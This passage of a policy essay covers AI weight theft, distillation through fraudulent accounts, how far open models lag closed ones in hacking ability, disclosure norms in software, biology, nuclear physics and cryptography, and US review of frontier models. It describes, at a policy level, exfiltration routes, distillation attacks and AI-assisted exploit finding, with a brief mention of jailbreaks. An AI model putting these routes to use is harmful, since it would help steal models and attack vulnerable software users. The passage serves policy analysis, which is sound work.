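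Theft is harder if the developer has never sent the weights to anyone. According to Zhang's summary, RAND, a research institute, ranks potential thieves on five levels, from amateurs to the most capable states running top-priority operations. The second level is one skilled person with a few weeks and up to $10,000. A developer should be able to stop that person, but probably not a major intelligence service that has made the theft a priority.

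The size of the weight files helps the defender a little. A closed model as big as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would take up about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte per parameter. A thief could copy that in about three hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from its servers to a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take 13 days, and somebody might notice. Such a limit wouldn't stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a disk.

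Distillation trains one model on another model's answers, so it doesn't require access to the other model's weights. In an early demonstration in March 2023, Stanford researchers trained the smallest version of LLaMA on 52,000 examples they had generated with one of OpenAI's models. This produced a passable assistant, called Alpaca, for less than $600.

Distillation on a commercial scale is harder to prove. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of sending Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 requests per account, which is not unusual for a programmer. Anthropic is best placed to interpret its own logs, but it can't show how much of a rival's progress came from Claude's answers rather than the rival's own work. The copying company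 also needs a good model to begin with, because a weak one can learn only so much from another model's answers.

A developer can reduce distillation by giving fewer users access to its model. When only 50 organisations have access, an account that sends thousands of odd questions stands out, and a rival can't open another account under a false name. Supporters of early-access programmes rarely mention this advantage, which disappears once the developer sells access to everyone.

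Finally, another company may publish its own weights, which is what small-time fraudsters have to wait for. Many of the strongest open models come from China. Some come from the United States too, including Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on December 1, 2026.

### How far behind open models are

All of these routes take time, and several groups have tried to measure how much. They usually take an open model and find how much earlier a closed model first did equally well.

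Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in general ability with an index of many tests. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. Epoch AI averaged the gap over every day from January to late May. For hacking, AISI compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. Barry used Epoch's index of hacking tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones.

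| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General ability, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

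The difference between public and private tests suggests that the shorter estimates of the lag may be too low. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to do well on questions that are on the internet, and Epoch suspects that makers of open models do this more. Epoch's four-month estimate also depends on counting an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is clearly better. If the open model has to score higher, the average lag is six months.

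Raschka's figures of 93 days and 64 days are both correct. Open models' lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better one, so it is smallest when measured on launch day. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out, which put the best American open model about three months behind the best Chinese one.

None of these measurements includes models that companies keep to themselves. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Epoch makes a similar point. If the developer of the flaw-finder used it internally for four months before selling access, and an open model matched it three months after that, the ability took seven months to become openly available. Estimates of how much time withholding a model gives defenders should count all seven months. Companies' unreleased models are reportedly far ahead of their public ones, so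 the measurements may currently understate the delay by a lot.

A lag in general ability can mislead people about a particular danger. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best open model overall, but its developer deliberately made it worse at hacking. GLM-5.3 led Epoch's hacking index in October. If the lag of six to seven months is counted back from its release in August, GLM-5.3 was about as good as the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues describe it as closer to Mythos Preview, because both can build complete attacks by themselves, which is the skill attackers had been missing. The two results can both be right, since the index covers many tests and the study covers one skill.

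Months are an imperfect measure of how far open models lag behind closed ones, because the same delay means a larger gap in ability when models improve quickly. Mozilla fitted a trend to the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. It found open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, whose task length was doubling every 5.5 months. Closed models could therefore complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If a closed model could do a task that takes a person 12 hours, an open model could do one that takes about seven.

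It isn't clear whether the lag between closed and open models is growing or shrinking. AISI found a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025 and a shorter one in 2026, but warned that this did not predict how soon open models would match the jump in April. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will pull ahead in one area by training directly on feedback from their many users. For hacking, a reasonable estimate is that an ability reaches published weights about half a year after it first appears in a closed product.

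### What can slow the spread across borders

A developer's first legal tool is the licence that comes with the weights. Chinese military researchers allegedly used Llama despite Meta's licence, and Tse and colleagues note that altered copies are often uploaded without the original restrictions. Licences do influence large companies, which have lawyers and something to lose, but not ransomware gangs.

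Governments can act before a model exists by restricting the chips that developers need to train it. The United States had already restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

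This could lengthen the lag significantly. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. If each new Kimi model is two months behind on the day it comes out and releases are six months apart, the lag grows from two months to eight before the next model arrives, and averages five. If releases are a year apart, it grows to fourteen months and averages eight. The rule would therefore add three months to the average lag even if each model were still only two months behind at release.

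That calculation assumes that nobody else will fill the gap, but somebody might. The rule doesn't apply to Amazon, and a company that is short of chips has more reason to distil. The controls also don't target dangerous models in particular, because the same chips can train a model to find flaws or to translate Swahili. They slow Chinese developers in general, which is part of their purpose.

China has also proposed controls. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), exporters would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to serve foreign customers through a website or an API. The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that the controls were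 partly meant to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The exemption makes sense, because a government can't control the export of a file that is already available worldwide. Beijing would have a chance to stop a dangerous open release beforehand if officials counted the first publication of a new model as an export that needs a licence, even a simplified one. Otherwise, a company could avoid the controls by publishing the model.

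Politicians in Washington debated a ban involving open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla. The unilateralist's curse applies to countries as well as companies, so a ban in one country would have had limited effect. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have been available to download, and American defenders would have lost the domestic alternatives.

Only an agreement that included both the United States and China could avoid this, and none exists. The declaration from the February 2025 summit in Paris endorsed open-source AI without addressing the most advanced models, and neither the US nor the UK signed it. Özcan and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes could start by developing common tests. They point to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose scientific advisers regularly review whether new chemistry affects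 the Chemical Weapons Convention.

There is some common ground to build on. A leading Chinese developer has endorsed a framework under which it should suspend the release of some models, and Moonshot gave up part of its model's hacking ability though no law required it. American and Chinese scholars have studied AI misuse together in unofficial talks. None of these steps is binding, and GLM-5.3 shows how much a company can publish while endorsing the principle that some models should be withheld.

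Breaches of an agreement on open weights would be easier to detect than breaches of most arms control agreements. Inspectors wouldn't need to search laboratories, because a company that published a forbidden model would do so publicly. But a penalty after publication couldn't undo the release and could only discourage other companies. The agreement would therefore have to require a test before publication, and the countries would have to trust whoever ran it.

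## Disclosure rules in software security, biology, nuclear physics and cryptography

An agreement to withhold dangerous weights would be new, but other fields have faced the same problem. Physicists tried to keep quiet about nuclear fission in 1939, biologists suspended some of their own experiments in 1974, and the US government treated encryption software as a weapon for decades. AI companies have borrowed most from software security. When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in 2019, it called its plan "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Shevlane and Dafoe point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that "responsible disclosure" is a software security term.

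### Software: a private report and a deadline

Someone who finds a security flaw in a hospital's scheduling program could tell everyone, including attackers, or tell only the company that makes the program, which may then do nothing. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise in which the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishes it after a set time.

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates such reports, divides the process into six steps. A researcher discovers the flaw and reports it to the vendor (the company or volunteers who maintain the software) or, if necessary, to a coordinator. The vendor confirms the flaw and decides how urgent it is, then develops and tests a remedy, usually a patch. The public then learns about the flaw. Finally, users install the patch, and a hospital stays vulnerable until its staff have done so.

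The deadline for fixing a flaw before the finder publishes it is mostly a matter of custom. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did a lot to make 90 days the usual figure, although CERT/CC's default is 45. The finder enforces the deadline by publishing the flaw on time, whether or not the vendor has a patch. This penalty also hurts the vendor's customers, and it works only if vendors believe the finder will carry it out.

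Vendors have good reason to believe that Project Zero will enforce its 90-day deadline. According to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team has granted five exceptions in 12 years, including for Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that were unusually hard to fix. Info-Tech Research Group reported some years ago that vendors patched 97.7% of the team's findings within 90 days, whereas patches took about six months when the team started in 2014. By that measure, compliance was very high, at least among vendors that Google was monitoring.

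### How long the deadline should be

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) presents an economic model of the disclosure deadline. In it, a body acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, sets the deadline, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. The vendor typically takes longer than is best for society, because working faster costs it money and its customers bear much of the damage from a delay. A shorter deadline gives the vendor a reason to release the patch sooner.

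In a simplified example with invented figures, a patch costs $2,025,000 divided by the number of days the vendor spends on it, so a patch in 45 days costs $45,000 and one in 90 days costs $22,500. Attacks cause losses of $1,000 a day while the flaw is secret and $10,000 a day once it is public, and the vendor pays a quarter of those losses.

A vendor with no deadline releases the patch on day 90, because that minimises its cost of 2,025/t + t/4 thousand dollars, where t is the number of days until release. The cost to society as a whole is 2,025/t + t thousand dollars, which is lowest on day 45.

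| Deadline | Patch arrives | Cost of the patch | Losses from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 90 | $22,500 | $90,000 | $112,500 |
| 45 days | Day 45 | $45,000 | $45,000 | $90,000 |
| 20 days | About day 28 | $71,000 | $105,000 | $176,000 |

With a 45-day deadline, the vendor finishes the patch on the day of publication, which can also happen in the full model. The 20-day deadline backfires because the vendor would rather miss it than pay to work that fast, so users spend more than eight days with a public flaw and no patch.

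The best disclosure deadline gets shorter when other people are more likely to find the same flaw. If rediscovery raised the cost of a secret flaw to $4,000 a day, the best deadline for society would be about 22 days. But this vendor won't meet a deadline much shorter than 28 days, so the best workable deadline is about 28 days. If AI also halved the cost of writing the patch, the shortest workable deadline would fall to about 20 days.

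Arora and colleagues show that a longer deadline doesn't always lead to a better patch, although vendors often ask for more time for this reason. The researchers also consider work-arounds, such as switching off the vulnerable feature until a patch arrives. If some users can do this, the deadline can be shorter, but that sometimes leaves users who can't worse off. A bank's security team might switch off a feature within hours of publication, while a small clinic may not hear about the flaw.

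### What AI has done to the 90 days

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders, sent this disclosure system far more flaws than it was designed to handle. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview and found 23,019 suspected flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were high or critical, which suggests that about 3,900 of the 6,202 are serious.

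Maintainers had received an estimated 530 reports of high or critical flaws and had patched 75, or 14%. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. The 90-day deadline had not passed for most of the reports, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many had more reports than they could handle. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so a volunteer who received ten at once and fixed them one after another would finish only six before the deadline.

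Anthropic's public dashboard counts flaws of every severity and shows what happened after the first 90 days. The May figures are from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures are from Anthropic (2026).

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
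| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws reported but apparently still open | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers are patching a larger share than before, but between those dates Anthropic reported more than six flaws for each one that maintainers fixed. At their recent pace of about three patches a day, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing reports. The real backlog is probably smaller, because 3,225 of the reports went out without an independent check and some will be false alarms. But outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 suspected flaws, so there are many more reports to come.

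Two of the most prominent finders responded in November by shortening their deadlines.

| Finder | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, plus 30 for users to install a patch | 90 days in total; 60 from February 2, 2027; 30 from January 3, 2028 |
| Anthropic, high and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days, for reports from January 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic, all other flaws | 90 days | 45 days, for reports from January 1, 2027 |

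Anthropic and Project Zero both argue that a flaw no longer stays secret for long. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different finders are discovering the same flaws more often as models improve. VulnCheck, a security company, noticed that maintainers had apparently released patches for several of Anthropic's findings before Anthropic reported them. In one case, the company AISLE had already found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic. This is good evidence that rediscovery happens, but neither Anthropic nor Project Zero said how often when announcing its policy change, and the best deadline depends heavily on that rate.

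Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether to delay publishing full technical details after a patch comes out. Anthropic will wait another 30 days, so that users have time to install the patch. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that Project Zero no longer sees much point in waiting, because attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. GLM-5.3 has done this with Firefox, so Project Zero seems to be right about skilled attackers. The wait may still hinder people who would only copy a published attack.

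They also disagree about whether less serious flaws should get more time. Silvanovich points out that a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely an attacker is to find it. But severity does affect how much harm the attacker can do, so a maintainer with ten reports should still fix the worst first. A single deadline is easier to automate, which matters to a team that now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. It also avoids arguments about ratings. Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company generally accepts the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer who calls a flaw "medium" gets 15 more days.

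Project Zero is moving in stages because of objections from vendors. Some warned that a sudden change would expose users while companies were still improving their processes. Others expected vendors to stop trying if they couldn't meet a very short deadline, like the vendor in the 20-day example. They also worried that staff would fix whichever flaw had the nearest deadline, even if another was more dangerous.

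Anthropic's own record shows that deadlines are hard to keep when there are so many reports. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that the company was holding serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier and should already have published. It gave those maintainers another 30 days. This was probably kinder to users than publishing everything at once, but it weakens the threat of publication that the system depends on. Anthropic tries to make the deadlines easier to meet by including a suggested patch where possible and agreeing on a pace with maintainers before sending a project many reports.

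People who find software flaws have also become better at showing that a flaw exists without revealing its details. Since July 2025, Project Zero has named the vendor and product within a week of reporting a flaw (Schneier, 2025, *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*). Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, which is a string of characters computed from the text that doesn't reveal its contents. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that the text hasn't changed. An AI developer could do the same with the test results it cites for withholding a model. Outsiders couldn't read the results at first, but once the developer published them, they could check whether it had altered them.

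Vulnerability disclosure still depends on private organisations choosing to follow their own rules. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) summarises an article in which Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity official, argues that disclosure has to become a coordinated national and international effort.

### Biology: grants and journals

Biologists have mostly restricted laboratory experiments and only occasionally publication. In July 1974, soon after researchers learned to splice genes from one organism into another, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, including some that could make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Scientists appear to have complied, although nobody could have punished them for refusing.

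In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research. Laboratories would match their precautions to the risk, and for riskier experiments they would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued detailed rules in 1976. Institutions that broke them could lose their grants. In 1981, NIH used this power to cut some of the funding of Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles who had tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without approval.

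NIH relaxed the rules over the following years as the experiments turned out to be safer than people had feared. The pause is probably the best precedent for a temporary restriction, because it lasted only seven months and ended with specific precautions. But the biologists of 1975 were a small group who depended on public grants and mostly had nothing to sell. NIH's rules didn't bind private companies, which followed them voluntarily.

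In 2011 a dispute arose over whether to publish the full details of research on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each created a version of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but rarely spread from one person to another. In December 2011 an advisory board to the US government asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work, though it had no power to order this.

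Flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on such experiments in January 2012 but extended it to a year. In March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind, unanimously about Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 about Fouchier's. New information suggested the viruses were less deadly than people had assumed, and health officials wanted to know which mutations to look for. Officials had also failed to find a practical way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them. Before publishing, Fouchier had to get an export licence from the Dutch government, which treated his manuscript as controlled technology. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June, while the pause was still in effect.

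The H5N1 case shows that anyone who plans to withhold something from the public but share it with approved users needs to have a system for approving them before a dispute starts. AI companies are in a better position here because they can cancel a user's access to a hosted model, whereas a scientist who has read the list of mutations will still know it.

Since then, US policy has focused on funding. The government stopped paying for some experiments of this kind in 2014 and resumed in 2017 with a special review. On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", research that makes a pathogen more harmful or contagious in ways that could seriously affect society. The order also ended such funding in China and other countries of concern. An institution that breaks the rules can lose access to federal life-science grants for up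 to five years.

The order gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the previous government's policy on this research, and the office missed that deadline. Because the pause is unclearly defined and the old policy has no replacement, researchers have to guess whether their work falls under it. The pause also leaves out laboratories that take no federal money. The order asked for a plan to cover them, but a funder has little power over laboratories it doesn't fund, and it would have just as little over most AI companies.

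### Nuclear physics: from silence to secrecy laws

Scientists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. The physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, realised that if each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, a chain reaction might power a bomb. Early in 1939 he asked physicists in the United States, Britain and France to stop publishing on the question. Many were sympathetic, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its measurements in *Nature* in April. Szilard and his colleagues then published theirs, since there was no longer much to protect. Within days of the French paper, German physicists wrote to their government about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

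The decision by Joliot-Curie's team to publish is one of the clearest historical cases of the unilateralist's curse. The team doubted that everyone else would stay silent and wanted credit for its work, but it wasn't reckless.

A second attempt in 1940 went better. Gregory Breit, a physicist in Wisconsin, set up a committee, and American journals sent it papers on uranium before printing them. Authors could keep the original submission date, so they didn't lose credit for a discovery if the journal held the paper until after the war. Scientists followed the arrangement, partly because most of the leading researchers were now in countries at war with Germany or friendly to its enemies.

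The results that stayed secret included Enrico Fermi's finding that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. A German measurement in 1941 wrongly suggested that graphite would not work, and Germany relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much this mattered. But the silence also aroused suspicion in the Soviet Union, where the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American papers on fission had disappeared and wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

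The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 replaced voluntary secrecy with a legal requirement. In the United States, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". It stays secret until officials decide otherwise. Under the original act, anyone who passed it on intending to harm the country could face the death penalty.

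Secrecy didn't preserve the American monopoly on nuclear weapons for long. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime project, had given the design to Soviet intelligence, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in 1949. In the 1960s, the US weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a design that experts judged workable. Nuclear weapons have spread slowly mainly because highly enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make.

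The law's most important test in court came in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from public sources and interviews. In March a federal judge ordered the magazine not to print it. While the appeal was pending, a researcher found some of the same information on the open shelves of a government library. In September a newspaper in Madison published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in the November issue.

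The injunction delayed the article for about six months and made it famous. No higher court decided whether the government can make a citizen's own ideas secret. The magazine obeyed the judge throughout, so the government could stop this publisher, but that was useless once somebody else had the same information.

### Cryptography: voluntary review and export licences

Cryptography worried governments because good encryption, which protects a bank's messages, also prevents the US National Security Agency (NSA) from reading a foreign army's. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key. In 1977 an NSA employee wrote to warn an engineering society that publishing such work might break the export laws.

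In 1981, after several years of argument, a committee of academics and officials recommended that cryptography researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The NSA could request changes, but researchers were free to ignore the requests. It seldom made any, and the scheme faded as good research appeared in more countries. The scheme avoided a fight with universities but probably kept very little secret.

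Secrecy had failed even before the scheme began. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography by the early 1970s and told nobody outside the intelligence services. Academics in the United States independently rediscovered them within a few years, and Britain revealed its earlier work only in 1997.

Export controls had more effect. Until 1996 US law classed strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it without a licence could bring ten years in prison. Companies therefore sold weaker versions abroad, often with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 university computers.

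The export controls slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, because large companies obeyed them, but did little to keep it from people who wanted it. Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread around the world. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. His supporters later printed the program's source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned it back into a computer.

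Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley student, sued the government in 1995 because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A district judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. A federal appeals court agreed in May 1999 by two votes to one, but then withdrew its decision to rehear the case. Before the rehearing, the government relaxed the rules, and from January 2000 people could publish encryption source code online after notifying officials. This gave Bernstein most of what he wanted, but it left no appeals ruling that would bind other courts.

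Many websites and browsers still supported weak export-grade encryption long after the end of the US law that had required it in exported software. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick them into using it, and by then it was easy to break. The restriction had weakened security for Americans as well as for the foreigners it was aimed at.

### How AI release compares

| | Can someone patch the danger? | Does secrecy end by a set date? | How many parties must agree? | What is the penalty? | Can outsiders rediscover it? |
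|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Usually, within weeks | Yes | The finder and usually one vendor | Publication before the patch is ready | Yes, and more often because of AI |
| Dangerous virus research | Sometimes, with a vaccine that may take years | No | Funders, laboratories and journals in several countries | Loss of grants | Yes, in a good laboratory |
| Nuclear weapon design | No | No | Every government that has the design | Prison | Yes, but the materials are scarce |
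| Strong encryption before 2000 | No, since the strength was the problem | No | Every country with good mathematicians | Prison or a fine for exporters | Yes, within a few years |
| Frontier AI model | Its findings, yes; its abilities, no | Only if the developer chooses a date | Every developer with a similar model | Often none | Yes, often within months |

Software is unusual among these fields because publishing a flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that an attacker may well find the flaw anyway, and that the vendor can usually write a patch in a few weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and the vendor can send it to users over the internet.

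Other kinds of knowledge lack some of these features. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to make a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Locksmiths were furious, because no vendor could replace the locks in every building. Disclosure is worse still in nuclear engineering, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

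Shevlane and Dafoe think much of AI research is more like the locks than like software, because AI often exploits people's habits rather than flaws in code. In one case they describe, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone and got a company to send them money. The fraud relied on people's trust in a voice they recognise, which a software update can't fix. Tools that detect AI-generated speech or text might help, but attackers can train their systems to avoid detection, and checking every phone call would be expensive and intrusive.

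This argument is strong for fake voices and propaganda, which were the main worries when the paper appeared. It is weaker for a model that finds software flaws, because vendors can patch the flaws it finds. In that respect, AI has moved closer to the software case since 2020. But the backlog of 4,458 reported flaws suggests that the old assumptions now fit even software less well, because a patch may arrive long after an attacker has found the flaw.

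Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common argument for publishing that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They think a researcher should ignore it and ask what decision the whole field ought to make. Joliot-Curie's decision to publish in 1939 shows why, since every physicist could have used the same excuse. But the rule is demanding for a developer whose rival has already published. Szilard gained nothing from silence after April 1939, and he was right to end it. The sensible reading is that a developer shouldn't treat an expected release as one that has already happened.

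Their framework also helps identify whom secrecy affects. A publication most helps people who have the skill to use its findings but not to discover them independently. The NSA's restrictions could not stop a foreign mathematician, and they made no difference to someone who couldn't run the software. They affected people in between, such as a foreign company that would have bought whatever browser was on sale. Withholding a model's weights probably works similarly, by delaying criminals who can run a model but not train one.

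### Where a defender-first window fits

Commey compares a defender-first window directly with disclosure in software security. Selected defenders deploy their protection where a vendor would write a patch, and an adversary obtains a substitute for the AI model where an attacker would rediscover the flaw. The comparison works well for each flaw that the AI finds. If Claude Mythos Preview finds a hole in a web browser, the browser's maker can write a patch, and a deadline gives the maker a reason to hurry.

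Software security's disclosure rules work badly for an AI model's general ability to find flaws. No vendor can remove this ability from the world the way a browser maker can fix a hole in its browser. There will also be more flaws to find after defenders have fixed the first list. Programmers write new code every day, some of it flawed, and the next model will find old flaws that this one missed.

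Suppose, with invented figures, that the flaw-finding model can find 1,000 flaws in software that hospitals use. Vendors fix 100 a month, but new versions add 40. When a six-month window ends, 640 flaws remain, and clearing them all would take almost 17 months from the start of the window. If programmers checked new code with the model before shipping it, and so added only 10 flaws a month, vendors would clear them all in about 11 months. A window therefore has a more lasting effect if programmers use it to change how they write software as well as to fix old code.

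Publishing an AI model's weights also has a different effect from publishing a software flaw. A published flaw is normally harmless to anyone who has installed the patch. When a developer publishes a model's weights at the end of a window, the people who used the time well are safer, but attackers gain a tool they can use against everyone else. GLM-5.3's weights came out in August 2026, and most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported were apparently still open in early November. An attacker with that model could look for the same flaws.

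In software, an outsider imposes the disclosure deadline on a company that would prefer to wait, whereas an AI developer usually sets its own deadline and can extend, shorten or ignore it. The closest equivalent in AI would be for an outside tester to report a dangerous ability to the developer and publish a general description after 30 days unless the developer has added safeguards. Testers who depend on the developer for access would find it hard to make such a threat, while Project Zero doesn't need Apple's permission to study an iPhone.

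Software security's disclosure rules fit jailbreaks of hosted models almost perfectly. Someone who discovers such a jailbreak can report it privately to one company, which can block it for every user the same day, so a 30-day deadline would be generous. The company can't block it this way in copies of a model that people have downloaded.

A developer running an early-access programme should therefore set separate timetables for disclosing the flaws and giving access to the model. The flaws can follow the ordinary rules, with 30 or 45 days for each report and more time for equipment that is hard to update, such as hospital scanners. Access to the model should depend on milestones like those Commey recommends and on how well the model's safeguards work. The milestones may not be met, or the safeguards ready, within 90 days, and a new jailbreak could make the safeguards less effective.

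## Government review and legal penalties

Someone who reveals a secret bomb design in the United States can go to prison, but an AI developer that publishes a dangerous model would break no comparable law. Governments have still gained some power over releases. The US government reviews certain models under an arrangement it calls voluntary, and California requires companies to follow their own published safety rules. The European Union can restrict a model's sale and fine the company behind it.

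### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the government's review of a model has four steps:

1. Officials develop a classified test of hacking ability and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
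2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

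An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days. Tillipman (2026) writes in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony a few hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from its former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. Trump signed the 30-day version 12 days later.

The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But that disclaimer covers only the section about the review, and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its existing power over exports to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5.

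Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often described it as a review before public release. It adds that the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model to themselves. The order also doesn't define a trusted partner. The government and a developer could therefore agree to extend the defender-first window indefinitely, keeping a flaw-finding model within a small group.

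The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. A criminal who used the flaw-finder on a hospital would be a target, but the company that released it would not. The main federal hacking law generally requires intent, so it would be difficult to use against a developer whose agent broke into a computer by accident.

The White House finished the framework, the detailed rules for the review, by its August 1 deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 it showed the rules to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish them. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) described one reported exemption in *White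 House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, but outsiders can't check how wide it is without the text of the rules.

More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to Trump in September asking him to publish the framework. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts. Protect Democracy, a legal group, sued for the records and received 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says these pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models it covers.

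### How OpenAI got clearance for GPT-5.6

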